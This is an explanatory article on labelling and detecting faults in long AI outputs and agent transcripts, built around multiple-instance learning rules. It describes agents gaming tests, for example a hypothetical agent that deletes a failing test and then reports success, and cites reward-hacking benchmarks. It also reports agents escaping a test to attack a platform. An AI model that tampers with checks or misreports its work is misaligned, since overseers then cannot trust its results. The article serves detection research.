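# Training and evaluating AI systems from sparse labels on long outputs and transcripts

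## Long outputs and the few labels they carry

Training or testing an AI system takes labels, which are verdicts on whether an output is right, wrong, safe or harmful. A single label is enough for a one-line answer, but language models now also write research reports and long chains of reasoning, and many of them work as agents. An agent is a language model that repeatedly writes some reasoning, takes an action such as editing a file, and reads the result. The record of such a run is a transcript (many papers call it a trace or a trajectory), and it can be longer than a novel. People rarely label a record like that line by line. They give one verdict on the whole thing or read only a few excerpts, so the labels are sparse.

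Most test sets for automatic judges contain outputs of a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words). *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) collects reports, surveys, stories and reasoning chains that average about 9,250 tokens. Agent transcripts are longer still. In the collection annotated for *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), the raw records of software-repair runs averaged about 617,000 tokens, including logging data, and the longest record of a web-research run had 7.5 million.

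Human reviewers cannot keep up with this volume of text. In August 2026, Semafor reported on the research nonprofit METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises to review roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files.

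### A transcript of 200 steps

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a program that sorts invoices by date. One of the program's automated tests fails because of the bug. The agent works for 200 steps, each consisting of one turn of reasoning and one action. It reads files, tries a repair, runs the tests, and tries something else. At step 140 it deletes the failing test. The remaining tests pass, and at step 200 the agent reports that the job is done.

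The invoice example is invented, but real agents do behave this way. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) opens with an agent that deletes failing tests and cites a developer who complained of this. For the benchmark, the researchers altered the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, so that an agent can pass only by cheating. GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, passed 76% of the time on one set of these tasks.

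The complete transcript is the whole, and each of its 200 steps is a part. In other cases, the parts may be tokens, sentences or longer excerpts. A whole or a part is positive if it has the property someone is looking for, which is usually undesirable, as in a medical test. If the property is tampering with tests, step 140 is positive and the other 199 are negative. Most people would call the transcript positive too, assuming that one such step is enough.

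Labels mean little until that property is carefully defined. The rubric in *FrogNano* (2026), a study of a small coding agent, distinguishes whether a cheating act is present from whether it is effective, meaning that it could plausibly have changed the score. If an agent weakens a hidden test but the grading program later overwrites the file, the cheating is present but ineffective. *hacktrace* (2026) likewise labels a transcript positive if the agent took a shortcut, even if the final program passes a hidden set of correctness tests. Step 140 could therefore get either label, depending on whether the label covers what the agent did or what it gained by it.

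There are two kinds of sparse label. One is the whole label, a single verdict on all 200 steps, such as "this transcript contains test tampering", which doesn't show where the tampering happened. Whole labels are often easy to produce because a program can generate them. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks where a run passes only if the final state satisfies the tests, with no credit for intermediate steps. For the invoice program, this kind of label would be "success", which would be wrong because the agent has removed the evidence. Even a correct whole label can leave out a lot about the run. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) shows a run whose label records only that the agent answered the question correctly, although it first went through eight wasted search cycles and a check that its own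 reasoning contradicts.

Part labels on excerpts have the opposite weakness. Suppose a reviewer cuts the transcript into twenty blocks of ten steps, picks three blocks at random and labels every step in them. She then has exact labels for thirty of the 200 steps and no information about the rest. The chance that her blocks include step 140, where the test is deleted, is 3/20, or 15%. In the other 85% of cases, all thirty labels are correct but negative, and she misses the deletion.

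### Why nobody labels every step

The plainest reason is time. Deshpande and colleagues had four annotators with experience in software engineering go through 148 traces span by span, a span being one logged operation, such as a call to a model or a tool. A software-repair trace had 32.6 spans on average and took 40 minutes to annotate, for which the annotator received $12.66. Four rounds of checking brought the total to about two hours. At the pace of that first reading, the 200-step transcript would take roughly four hours, and a thousand transcripts like it would keep one person busy for two working years before anyone had checked a single label. (Spans and steps differ in size, so this is only an order of magnitude.)

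Asking annotators for fewer labels saves less time than one might hope. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected only two labels for each of 184 failure logs: which agent in a team was responsible, and at which step it made the decisive mistake. The dataset, Who&When, took three experts 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log, although the logs average only some 22 steps. To pick out one step, an annotator still has to follow the whole log, and sometimes has to visit the websites the agent visited. For one of the agent systems, the researchers labelled only a random subset of the available tasks because its long logs were too laborious to label. Labels therefore tend to be scarcest for the longest outputs.

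Language models can do some of the reading. In tests by Huang and colleagues, a model annotated a run in three to five seconds, at a fraction of a cent per call. Budgets still limit how much a model can read. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a fresh instance of Claude read each trace in full, and the budget covered only 96 traces from a larger corpus. People also have to check the model's labels. Zhao and colleagues had 1,794 coding-agent runs with more than 63,000 steps, and judged that labelling by hand alone would be "prohibitively expensive". They had Claude Opus 4.6 draft the annotations, and then two people reviewed the complete transcript and settled every label. The drafts saved the reviewers some writing but may not have saved them much reading.

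Expertise sets the price as much as length does. Chen and colleagues paid about $2,260 for scores on 640 research reports, or $3.50 a report, but their annotators judged structure, presentation and bias and did not check the facts exhaustively. The medical part of the same collection rests on eight graduate students with backgrounds in medicine or biology, whose work cost about RMB 58,000 and supplied 90 comparisons between reports. For cheating in code, *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) relied on three software engineers who use coding agents daily. (Reward hacking is earning a good score without doing the task, as at step 140.)

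Expert labellers also disagree with each other. For *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked computer-science students to find the step that introduced the decisive error in failed runs averaging 156 steps. When two students independently labelled the same run, they chose the same step in 40.3% of pairs and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%. They agreed far more often than they would have by guessing at random, but a single student's label is still weak evidence of which step introduced the error.

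Other studies report better agreement, usually as a kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators agree on 91% of answers and chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.41/0.50 = 0.82. Annotators identifying the step where a run went critically wrong reached a kappa of 0.73 in *CodeTracer* (2026) and 0.674 on the longer, code-heavy runs in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026). The *CodeTracer* annotators had the reference solution and traced back from the failing test. Zhao and colleagues report 0.78 to 0.94 across their main labels, but both of their annotators worked from a machine's draft, which may have raised their agreement.

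Annotators seem to agree more often on verdicts about a whole run than on step labels. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, two annotators agreed on whether a run had completed its task in 89% to 99% of cases, with kappas from 0.77 to 0.88. The runs and instructions differed from those for the step labels, so the comparison is only suggestive. It does fit the invoice example, where two reviewers will easily agree that the agent cheated. But if the agent had already written at step 131 that the test looked outdated, they may well disagree about whether the run went wrong there or at step 140.

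### Four uses for the same labels

How much sparseness matters depends on what the labels are for.

One use of these labels is to judge a new output or transcript as a whole. For example, a company may want to know which of its new transcripts contain tampering. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a set of very long software tasks, a language model helped to give each of 1,300 runs a suspicion score from 0 (honest engineering) to 1. A score near 0.3 marks the first action that looks like an exploit, and 0.85 or more marks a deliberate bypass in the submitted work. Building or checking such a scorer requires transcripts labelled as a whole, some with tampering and some without, but doesn't strictly require labels on individual steps.

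Locating the faulty part is a separate and harder job. A developer who wants to restore the deleted test or find out what led to the deletion needs the step number. On the Who&When logs, Zhang and colleagues found that the best automatic method named the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step 14.2% of the time. Zhang and colleagues report that a newer model with a purpose-built search procedure reached 24.1% on the longer runs of LongRCA Bench. Checking a method for locating faults requires at least some labels on parts, whatever the method learns from.

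Training the model that produced the output demands more of a label than either of these, because the model changes in response to the label and, in effect, searches for cases where it is wrong. If passing tests earn a reward, training makes whatever led to passing tests more likely, including step 140 in the invoice run. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) argue in *SpecBench* that once agents write more code than developers can review, the test suite becomes the only oversight left. They gave agents one set of visible tests and held back another set that combined the same features. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but a gap remained on the held-back tests.

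The last use is estimating how often a system fails, for example the share of all runs in which the agent tampers with tests. This requires trustworthy verdicts on a sample of runs that resembles the runs in actual use, but no detector or step numbers. Many labelled collections are unsuitable for this. Who&When and LongRCA Bench contain only failed runs, so they cannot provide a failure rate, however careful their labels are.

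### Detectors and how to score them

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, here "tampering" and "no tampering". Most classifiers first produce a score, then compare it with a threshold to choose a class. Three types are very common in work on long outputs.

- A **probe** is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of a language model, the numbers it computes while it processes text, instead of the text itself. The detectors in *hacktrace* are of this type: they read a coding agent's internal states as it writes, and look for signs of a shortcut.
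- An **LLM judge** is a language model that reads the transcript and gives a verdict in response to instructions, such as "did this agent tamper with the tests?" Some judges get extra training for the purpose.
- A **reward model** gives an output a score that serves to train another model or to pick the best of several outputs. One that gave the invoice transcript a high score because the remaining tests pass would teach the agent to delete tests.

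Suppose 50 of 1,000 transcripts contain a deleted test, and a detector flags 40 of those 50 along with 19 of the 950 clean transcripts. Its recall, the share of positives it catches, is 40/50 = 80%. Its false-positive rate, the share of negatives it wrongly flags, is 19/950 = 2%. About two thirds of the 59 flagged transcripts contain a deleted test. If only 5 transcripts in 1,000 contained one, a detector with the same recall and false-positive rate would catch 4 and raise about 20 false alarms, so about five in six of its flags would be wrong.

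Lowering the threshold raises both rates, because the detector catches more tampering but also flags more clean runs. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half. Suppose two transcripts with deleted tests score 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The positive scores higher in five of the six positive-negative pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Perfect ranking gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless at the very low false-positive rates needed when faults are rare.

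All of these measures can be calculated over whole outputs or over their parts, and the results are not interchangeable. A false-positive rate of 1% on transcripts means that one in every hundred clean runs is wrongly flagged, while the same rate on steps means about two false alarms in the invoice transcript alone.

The measures are also only as good as the labels behind them. Zhong and colleagues could measure recall cleanly because an impossible task can be passed only by cheating. Their judges, two Claude models from 2025, caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short programming problems and 42% to 65% on larger tasks that spanned several files. They could not measure the false-positive rate as cleanly. For negatives, they used runs that had passed the ordinary, unaltered tasks. When they read some of the runs that the judges had flagged in this set, most were real cheating, so the share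 of these runs that the judges flagged was only an upper limit on the false-positive rate.

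## How the verdict on a whole can depend on its parts

The invoice transcript counts as tampered with because one of its 200 steps deletes a test. This verdict depends on the rule that one bad step makes the whole transcript bad. That rule suits test tampering but not boredom, since one boring page doesn't make a 40-page report boring. Any method that learns about steps from verdicts on transcripts, or the reverse, needs a rule that relates the labels of the parts to the label of the whole. Researchers worked out the main candidates between 1997 and 2010, mostly using molecules and photographs as examples.

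### Key rings and molecules

*Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles* (Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez, 1997) explains the problem with a story about a locksmith who wants to know what shape of key opens an office supply room. Every member of staff has a key that opens it, but they each hand him a whole key ring without saying which key it is, and he can't try any of the keys in the door. He has to infer the shape by comparing the rings.

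The practical problem behind the story was drug design. A drug molecule typically works by fitting into a pocket of a much larger molecule. Some of its bonds rotate, so it can take many shapes, and usually only one or a few of those shapes fit. A measurement shows whether the molecule works but not which shape was responsible. The molecule is the key ring (a bag, in the multiple-instance literature) and each shape is a key (an instance). Dietterich and colleagues mention that an older chemistry program, Meta-DENDRAL, faced the same difficulty. It had to learn which bonds break inside a measuring instrument from the fragments of whole molecules.

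They tested their methods on musks, molecules that smell musky to people. The larger of their two data sets had 102 molecules, 39 of them musks, with 6,598 shapes, or about 65 per molecule. The best method searched for a range of shape measurements that covered at least one shape of every musk and no shape of any other molecule. It classified 89.2% of the molecules correctly. An ordinary decision-tree program, which treated every shape of a musk as a positive example, got 58.8% right, slightly worse than always answering "not a musk" (61.8%). It wrongly classified 35 of the 63 other molecules as musks, because one misclassified shape among dozens was enough to make it call the whole molecule a musk.

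The decision tree also lacked the hint that a simple range of measurements would be enough, which explains part of that gap independently of the multiple shapes. A fairer comparison is with three methods that had this hint but still ignored the multiple-instance problem, which scored between 66.7% and 75.5%.

### The standard assumption

The rule behind the musk experiment is the standard assumption: a whole is positive exactly when at least one of its parts is positive. Write yᵢ = 1 if part i is positive and yᵢ = 0 if it is negative, and let Y be the label of the whole. Then, for n parts,

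Y = max(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ)

For the invoice transcript, y₁₄₀ = 1 and the other 199 labels are 0, so the maximum is 1 and the transcript is positive. A second tampering step would not change that verdict.

Maron and Lozano-Pérez (1997) used the same rule in their Diverse Density method and applied it beyond chemistry, for example to learn a description of a person from a series of pictures containing that person. A molecule has only one of its shapes at a time, but the regions of a picture exist side by side, as do the passages of a document or the steps of a transcript, so several of them can jointly determine the label. Foulds and Frank (2010), in *A review of multi-instance learning assumptions*, point out that the standard assumption is not guaranteed to hold in such cases. A photograph shows a waterfall if one region of it does, but a beach scene requires both sand and water, because sand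 alone could belong to a desert and water alone to the open sea.

The standard assumption also treats the two classes differently. Suppose a proof has twelve steps and step 7 is wrong. If "wrong" is the positive class, y₇ = 1, the maximum is 1 and the proof is wrong, which is how mathematicians judge proofs. If "right" is the positive class, eleven steps have the label 1 and the maximum is again 1, so the proof would count as right because it contains at least one right step. The correct rule for "right" is that every step must be right, which is a minimum:

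1 − max(y₁, …, yₙ) = min(1 − y₁, …, 1 − yₙ)

The left side is the label "right" for the whole proof, and each term on the other side is that label for one step. Both sides describe the same judgement, but a program that takes the maximum gives the correct answer only if "wrong" is stored as 1. Many data sets instead store 1 for each correct step, so it is easy to take the maximum by mistake.

The positive class can be a desired property as well as a fault. A long answer contains the phone number the user asked for if at least one passage does, so "contains the number" is the positive class. An answer is free of wrong phone numbers only if every passage is, so to fit the standard assumption, the positive class there has to be "contains a wrong number".

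### Rules with several kinds of part

A beach scene must contain both sand and water, so its parts need more than one kind of label. *A Two-Level Learning Method for Generalized Multi-instance Problems* (Weidmann, Frank and Pfahringer, 2003) defines three rules for labeling a whole from parts of several kinds. Let N(c) be the number of parts of kind c in the whole.

Under the **presence rule**, a whole is positive if it contains at least one part of every required kind:

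N(c) ≥ 1 for every required kind c

Suppose the door in the key-ring story has several different locks, so a useful ring must have a key for each. Similarly, a rough definition of a password leak in an agent transcript might require one step that reads a password and another that sends data to an outside address. An agent that only reads the password may be logging in, and most runs that send data out are harmless. This makes learning harder than under the standard assumption, where a learner can look for parts that never occur in negative wholes. Weidmann and colleagues note that in this setting, parts of a required kind can occur in negative wholes too.

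The **threshold rule** requires a minimum number of each kind, and the minimum t(c) can differ between kinds:

N(c) ≥ t(c) for every required kind c

The verdict on a whole can depend on whether it contains enough of each of several kinds of part. For example, a transcript might count as a password-guessing attack if it contains at least ten failed log-ins and at least one successful one. A single failed log-in followed by a success is more likely to be the result of a typing error.

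The **count rule** adds an upper limit z(c):

t(c) ≤ N(c) ≤ z(c) for every required kind c

Weidmann and colleagues describe a company whose departments each need enough orders in a day to be efficient, but not so many that they are overloaded. Similarly, a tutor's help in a long conversation might count as well judged if the tutor gives between two and five hints, because with fewer the student stays stuck and with more the tutor has solved the problem for them.

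The upper limit affects how much a reviewer has to read. Ten failed log-ins and a success in the first half of a transcript settle the verdict, so the reviewer can stop there. When a tutoring session has an upper limit on hints, a reviewer who counts three in the first half has to read the rest, because it may contain ten more.

These rules form a hierarchy. The count rule becomes the threshold rule if the upper limits are too high to matter, the threshold rule becomes the presence rule if every minimum is 1, and the presence rule becomes the standard assumption if only one kind is required. A learner that assumes a more general rule has more to work out from the same labels. Weidmann and colleagues measured this on artificial data that followed the rules exactly. When a single kind of part decided the label, Diverse Density, which is built for the standard assumption, classified 99.4% to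 100% of the wholes correctly. Their own more general learner, which counts parts in different regions of the data and discards irrelevant features, got 94.3% to 100%. But when two kinds were required, the general learner got 94.5% to 100%, while a classifier that used no such rule got 79% to 84%. The size of these differences may not carry over to real transcripts, which are messier.

### Attracting and repelling examples

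Even the count rule cannot express "any three of these five", because each kind on its list is compulsory. Scott, Zhang and Brown (2005) proposed a rule that can. As Foulds and Frank describe it, the rule uses a set of k attracting examples and a set of k′ repelling examples. Let A be the number of attracting examples that at least one part of the whole closely resembles, and R the same number for the repelling examples. The whole is positive if

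A ≥ r and R ≤ s

where r and s are fixed numbers. In the original version, the examples are points in a space of measurements and "closely resembles" means lying within a set distance. For text, they could be sample passages, with some measure of similarity in meaning.

Suppose a doctor lists five warning signs that an answer about chest pain should mention and two pieces of advice that would be dangerous. An answer might count as acceptable if it mentions at least three of the warning signs and gives neither piece of advice, so r = 3 and s = 0. Many checklists for grading long answers have roughly this form.

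The count rule can also exclude something, by setting its upper limit to zero. The attraction-repulsion rule can't count repetitions. If four paragraphs describe the same warning sign, A goes up by one, not four. So neither rule is a special case of the other. Foulds and Frank report a combined version by Tao and colleagues (2004), in which each attracting or repelling item has its own minimum and maximum count.

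### Rules in which every part contributes

Under the standard assumption, a handful of parts settle the matter and the rest are irrelevant. The survey *Multiple Instance Learning* (2016) contrasts this with a second broad family, the collective assumption, in which all parts contribute. Xu proposed it in 2003, and Foulds and Frank identify the specific formula behind his algorithms. If pᵢ is the probability that part i is positive, then

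P(Y = 1) = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

If the part labels are certain, each pᵢ is 0 or 1 and the result is the share of positive parts. Turning that share into a yes-or-no verdict requires choosing a cut-off, such as 0.5. The rule suits properties that are spread through the text. For example, a long explanation is too technical for a beginner if most of its paragraphs are, but one difficult paragraph isn't enough. The rule would not work for test tampering, because the invoice transcript would score only 1/200, or 0.005.

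The formula treats the parts as a sample from a larger population belonging to that whole, so their average estimates the population's average. This makes the collective rule convenient for anyone who labels only excerpts. The reviewer who labels three random blocks of the invoice transcript can estimate the average over all its steps without bias. She can't estimate the maximum this way, because her blocks will usually miss step 140, and the maximum over her labels is then 0.

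Equal influence is often too strict. An executive summary usually matters more to the reader than an appendix, and a factual claim more than a greeting. The **weighted collective rule** gives each part a positive weight wᵢ, which depends on what the part is like:

P(Y = 1) = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Foulds and Frank note that this rule can closely imitate the standard assumption if positive parts get very large weights and all others get weights near zero. But the imitation depends on the transcript's length. Suppose a tampering step weighs 1,000 and every other step weighs 1. The 200-step transcript then scores 1,000/1,199, or about 0.83, well above a cut-off of 0.5. A 5,000-step transcript with the same act would score 1,000/5,999, or about 0.17, and pass as clean. At this cut-off, a fixed ratio of weights works only while the ordinary steps together don't outweigh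 the tampering step.

A related rule adds the contributions instead of averaging them. Each part adds its weight, which can be positive or negative, to the total, and the whole is positive if the total plus a constant is at least zero. An examiner uses this rule when they award points, deduct penalties and compare the result with a pass mark. A long answer can then pass by collecting many small points, whereas length alone doesn't raise an average.

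Some whole labels are scores rather than yes-or-no verdicts, such as a severity rating from 0 to 10 for a safety incident. For such labels, Ray and Page (2001) assumed that one "primary" part determines the score of the whole. A transcript's severity might be that of its worst step, which extends the standard assumption to numbers. For overall writing quality, an average of the parts' scores would fit better.

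Choosing the rule that best predicts whole labels can mislead, because a rule can predict well without describing how the labels came about. On the musk data, Frank and Xu (2003), in *Applying propositional learning algorithms to multi-instance data*, dropped the standard assumption and still got results competitive with methods designed for multiple-instance problems. Their method gives every shape the label of its molecule, weights the shapes so that each molecule counts equally in training, and averages the predictions for the shapes of a new molecule. Foulds and Frank take this and similar results as a sign that the standard assumption may matter less for musks than Dietterich and colleagues had thought. That seems right about prediction, but it doesn't show that muskiness is an average over shapes. A developer who wants to know which shape binds, or which step deleted the test, still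 needs the rule that describes how the label came about.

### Order and relations between parts

All the rules so far ignore the order of the parts, which is a serious flaw for the password leak. If the agent sends data to an outside address at step 30 and first reads the password at step 160, it cannot have leaked the password at step 30, but a rule that only requires both kinds of step would still report a leak. Even if the agent reads the password first, the data it sends out may have nothing to do with the password. A more accurate rule is that some step sends out what an earlier step read. The verdict then depends on the order of the two steps and on how their contents are related.

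Contradictions are another example. Page 3 of a report may give a company's revenue as $40 million and page 37 may give it as $55 million. Either figure could be correct, so a reviewer who labels the pages separately might mark both as fine. Similarly, the verdict on an agent's run can depend on whether a later step corrects an earlier mistake.

Zhou and colleagues (2009) developed a multiple-instance method that takes account of relations between parts. In Foulds and Frank's account, the method represents each whole as a graph, with a point for every part and a line between any two parts whose distance is below a set limit. The label of the whole may then depend on the pattern of lines as well as on the parts. Such a graph could help to identify a padded report, because eight paragraphs that repeat nearly the same idea would form a tight cluster, while eight paragraphs on different ideas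 would be scattered. The graph alone would not record the order of the paragraphs.

A simpler remedy is to treat each pair of pages as a part. A pair is positive if its pages contradict each other, and the report contains a contradiction exactly when at least one pair is positive, so the standard assumption holds again. The drawback is that n pages or steps make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 19,900 for a 200-step transcript. Pairs also don't capture relations that involve more than two steps.

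Alternatively, each step can keep its own label, but the annotator judges it in light of everything before it. "Sends out a password that an earlier step read" is then a property of a single step, and one such step makes the transcript positive. These labels are more informative but take longer to produce. An annotator cannot label step 160 correctly without knowing what happened at step 30, so this approach loses much of the time saved by labelling only excerpts.

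### One report under eight rules

Suppose an editor receives an AI-written market report of ten paragraphs and has to decide whether to send it back for correction, which is the positive verdict. She labels every paragraph:

- paragraphs 2, 4 and 7 each make an unsupported claim;
- paragraph 6 gives a wrong figure;
- paragraph 10 has no fault and contains a disclaimer that nobody has checked the figures;
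- the other five paragraphs are fine.

Four of the ten paragraphs are therefore faulty. The table applies eight rules to these labels. The numbers in the conditions are invented, but an editor could reasonably adopt any of the rules. Under the count rule, for instance, she sends back a report with a few faults of each kind, but keeps one with more faults and rewrites it herself because she doesn't trust the system to repair it. Under the attraction-repulsion rule, she accepts rough drafts as long as they carry a disclaimer.

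| Rule | Send the report back if… | What the labels give | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | at least one paragraph is faulty | 4 faulty | send back |
| Presence | it has an unsupported claim and a wrong figure | 3 and 1 | send back |
| Threshold | it has at least 2 unsupported claims and at least 2 wrong figures | 3 and 1 | keep |
| Count | it has 1 or 2 unsupported claims and 1 or 2 wrong figures | 3 and 1 | keep |
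| Attraction-repulsion | it has at least 2 of 3 fault types (unsupported claim, wrong figure, copied passage) and no disclaimer | 2 types, 1 disclaimer | keep |
| Collective | the share of faulty paragraphs is at least 0.5 | 4/10 = 0.40 | keep |
| Weighted collective | the weighted share is at least 0.5, with weight 5 for a wrong figure and 1 for anything else | 8/14 = 0.57 | send back |
| Order | a wrong figure comes before any disclaimer | paragraph 6 comes before paragraph 10 | send back |

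Four rules send the report back and four don't. Two editors could therefore agree on the label of every paragraph and still disagree about the report because they apply different rules. Reading more carefully would not resolve the disagreement. If a data set contains only their verdicts on whole reports, the disagreement looks the same as a mistake by one of them.

The rules also differ in how a writer, or an AI system in training, can change the verdict. If the system adds five faultless paragraphs and corrects nothing, the weighted share falls from 8/14 to 8/19, or 0.42, and the weighted collective rule no longer sends the report back. Under the standard assumption, adding paragraphs has no effect, and the system has to fix all four faulty ones to change the verdict.

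## What a label on the whole reveals about its parts

Under the standard assumption, a negative label on a transcript means that every step in it is good, so a reviewer who marks a 200-step run as free of tampering has in effect labelled all 200 steps. A positive label means only that at least one step is bad, and leaves open which steps are bad or how many. Whether such labels are enough to train a step detector depends mostly on how often good steps like those in positive transcripts also appear in negative ones.

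### Copying the label to every step

The simplest method is to give each step the label of its transcript and then train an ordinary classifier on the steps. The decision-tree program in the musk experiment did this with molecules and their shapes. In the invoice transcript, only step 140 is bad, so 199 of the 200 copied labels (99.5%) are wrong. The witness rate is the share of parts that are positive within a positive whole, which here is 1/200, or 0.5%. The error rate among the copied positive labels is always one minus the witness rate.

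Labels copied from negative transcripts are all correct, so the only possible error is a good step labeled "bad". A classifier can learn despite this one-sided noise, even when 99.5% of the labels copied from positive transcripts are wrong, if good steps also appear often enough in negative transcripts.

Blum and Kalai (1998), in *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples*, turned this observation into a proof for the case where all steps are independent. Suppose every step in every transcript has a 0.5% chance of being bad, whatever the other steps are. Pick one step at random from each transcript and give it the transcript's label. A bad step always gets the label "positive". A good step gets it by mistake only if at least one of the other 199 steps is bad, which has the probability

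1 − 0.995¹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.63

This probability is the same for every good step, because the other steps don't depend on that step. The result is an ordinary collection of single steps in which a fixed 63% of the good ones have the wrong label, and any method that can handle this kind of noise can learn from it.

The theorem requires that all parts be independent draws from the same source and that the type of classifier be efficiently learnable from examples with one-sided random noise. The second condition excludes little in practice. Diochnos, Sloan and Turán (2012) note that every problem known to be efficiently learnable from clean labels is also known to be learnable with this noise, although nobody has proved that this is always true.

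### How the gap closes

A learner can tell the two kinds of step apart because bad steps appear in positive transcripts 100% of the time and good steps only 63% of the time. Suppose ten transcripts each contain a deletion of a failing test, and all ten are positive. If deletions were harmless, the chance of this would be 0.63¹⁰, or about 1%. That is decent evidence that deletions are bad, but a learner that tests 1,000 harmless kinds of step this way should expect about ten of them to appear only in positive transcripts by chance.

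At a bad-step rate of 5%, almost no evidence remains. A good step appears in a positive transcript with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁹⁹, or 99.996%. A learner would need about 125,000 occurrences of a harmless kind of step to have a 99% chance of seeing it at least once in a negative transcript. The table shows how the gap depends on the bad-step rate and the number of steps.

| Bad-step rate | Steps per transcript | Negative transcripts | Good steps in positive transcripts | Gap (percentage points) | Bad steps per 1,000 transcripts |
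|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 200 | 90% | 9.5% | 90.5 | 100 |
| 0.5% | 200 | 37% | 63% | 37 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 200 | 0.0035% | 99.996% | 0.004 | 10,000 |
| 5% | 20 | 36% | 62% | 38 | 1,000 |
| 0.5% | 2,000 | 0.0044% | 99.996% | 0.004 | 10,000 |

The gap depends almost entirely on the average number of bad steps per transcript. It is usable when there is about one and almost gone when there are ten. A developer whose agent makes many small mistakes would learn more from labels on 20-step segments than from labels on complete runs, but would need ten times as many labels to cover the same text. When faults are very rare, the gap is wide, but there are few bad steps to learn from.

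A high witness rate can therefore be misleading. When 5% of steps are bad, one in twenty copied positive labels is correct, compared with about one in 127 when 0.5% are bad. The labels at 5% are more accurate but nearly worthless, because hardly any transcripts are negative and can serve as a comparison.

### Ranking steps is easier than labelling them

A classifier trained on copied labels learns to estimate how often each kind of step appears in a positive transcript. At the 0.5% rate, an ideal classifier would give bad steps a score of 1 and good steps a score of 0.63. Its AUROC on steps would be perfect because every bad step scores higher than every good one, but at the usual threshold of 0.5 it would classify every step as bad.

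A threshold of 0.8 would fix this. If steps are independent, the developer can find a suitable threshold, because a good step's score nearly equals the share of positive transcripts (also about 63% here). Without independence, different kinds of good step have different scores, and the developer doesn't know how close the highest score is to 1.

Doran and Ray (2016), in *Multiple-Instance Learning from Distributions*, tested this difference between ranking and labelling. They trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on copied labels and compared it with four versions designed for multiple-instance problems. The 55 data sets included molecules, photographs, newsgroup texts and birdsong, and 45 of them had part labels, which they used only for testing. Measured by AUROC on parts, label copying had the best average rank of the five methods. On wholes, it did not differ significantly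 from the best. Doran and Ray think Dietterich and colleagues got such poor results from label copying because they measured accuracy instead of ranking.

The average hides some bad failures. On one newsgroup data set, label copying reached an AUROC of 0.98 on parts. On another it got 0.45, which is worse than chance, while two of the specialised methods got 0.94. The classifier may matter too. *Multi Instance Learning For Unbalanced Data* (2018) reports that some known problems with label copying are much less likely with neural networks than with linear classifiers.

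Doran and Ray also proved that ordinary training on copied labels can produce a good ranking, but the number of examples their guarantee requires grows with the fourth power of 1/p, where p is the share of the rarer kind of part. If 0.5% of steps are bad, this factor alone is 1.6 billion. The theorem therefore gives little assurance when faults are rare, although it sets only an upper limit on the number of examples needed, and their experiments suggest that real data require far fewer.

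### Steps that depend on each other

The steps of a real transcript are not independent. An agent that deletes a test has usually just seen it fail several times, so repeated failures will appear in positive transcripts more often than steps like opening a file. The label noise is still one-sided, but some kinds of good step are mislabeled more often than others.

Doran and Ray showed that parts can be learnable even so, under two conditions. Positive parts must never occur in negative wholes, and there must be some minimum chance γ, greater than zero, with which every kind of negative part occurs in a negative whole. Their proof uses a cautious learner. It considers only detectors that call every step from the negative transcripts good, and among these it picks the one that flags the most steps from the positive transcripts. The number of labelled examples it needs is at most proportional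 to

(1/εγ) · (d · log(1/εγ) + log(1/δ))

where ε is the error rate on steps that the developer will tolerate, δ is the chance of ending up with a worse detector than that, and d measures how flexible the detectors are. In the independent case, γ is the gap from the table, written as a proportion. It falls from 0.37 to 0.000037 when the bad-step rate rises from 0.5% to 5%, which multiplies the number of examples by about 10,000, even before the logarithm.

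Wrongly labeling a whole transcript negative harms this learner much more than wrongly labeling one positive. A false positive does limited harm because it only adds to noise the method already tolerates. But if a reviewer overlooks one deleted test and labels the transcript negative, the learner has to treat that deletion as a good step, and may then accept all similar deletions.

The condition on γ fails when two steps always occur together. Suppose the project keeps a list of its tests, and an agent removes a test's name from the list whenever it deletes the test, but never edits the list otherwise. Only the deletion is tampering. Consider three detectors: one flags the deletion, one flags the edit to the list, and one flags both. They give the same verdict on every transcript, so more labels on whole transcripts could not show which detector is right. Doran and Ray describe the same problem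 with photographs in which forks and spoons always appear side by side. A learner cannot tell from labels on such photographs which object is the spoon. When an agent in training is rewarded only for its final result, its developer faces the same ambiguity about which step earned the reward.

Label copying would give both steps a score of 1, and a detector that flags the edit to the list would classify every transcript correctly until the pattern changed. If a developer then renamed a test and updated the list, the detector would raise a false alarm. If an agent deleted a test without changing the list, the detector would miss the tampering.

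A single honest run in which someone edits the list without deleting a test would be enough to tell the two steps apart, provided its label is correct. One label on the edit itself would also be enough. If one in 1,000 edits occurs in a negative transcript, labels on whole transcripts can eventually separate the two steps, but it takes about 3,000 edits to have a 95% chance of seeing one such case. A developer who suspects a pairing like this would do better to create the missing case on purpose.

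### Problems that no efficient program can solve

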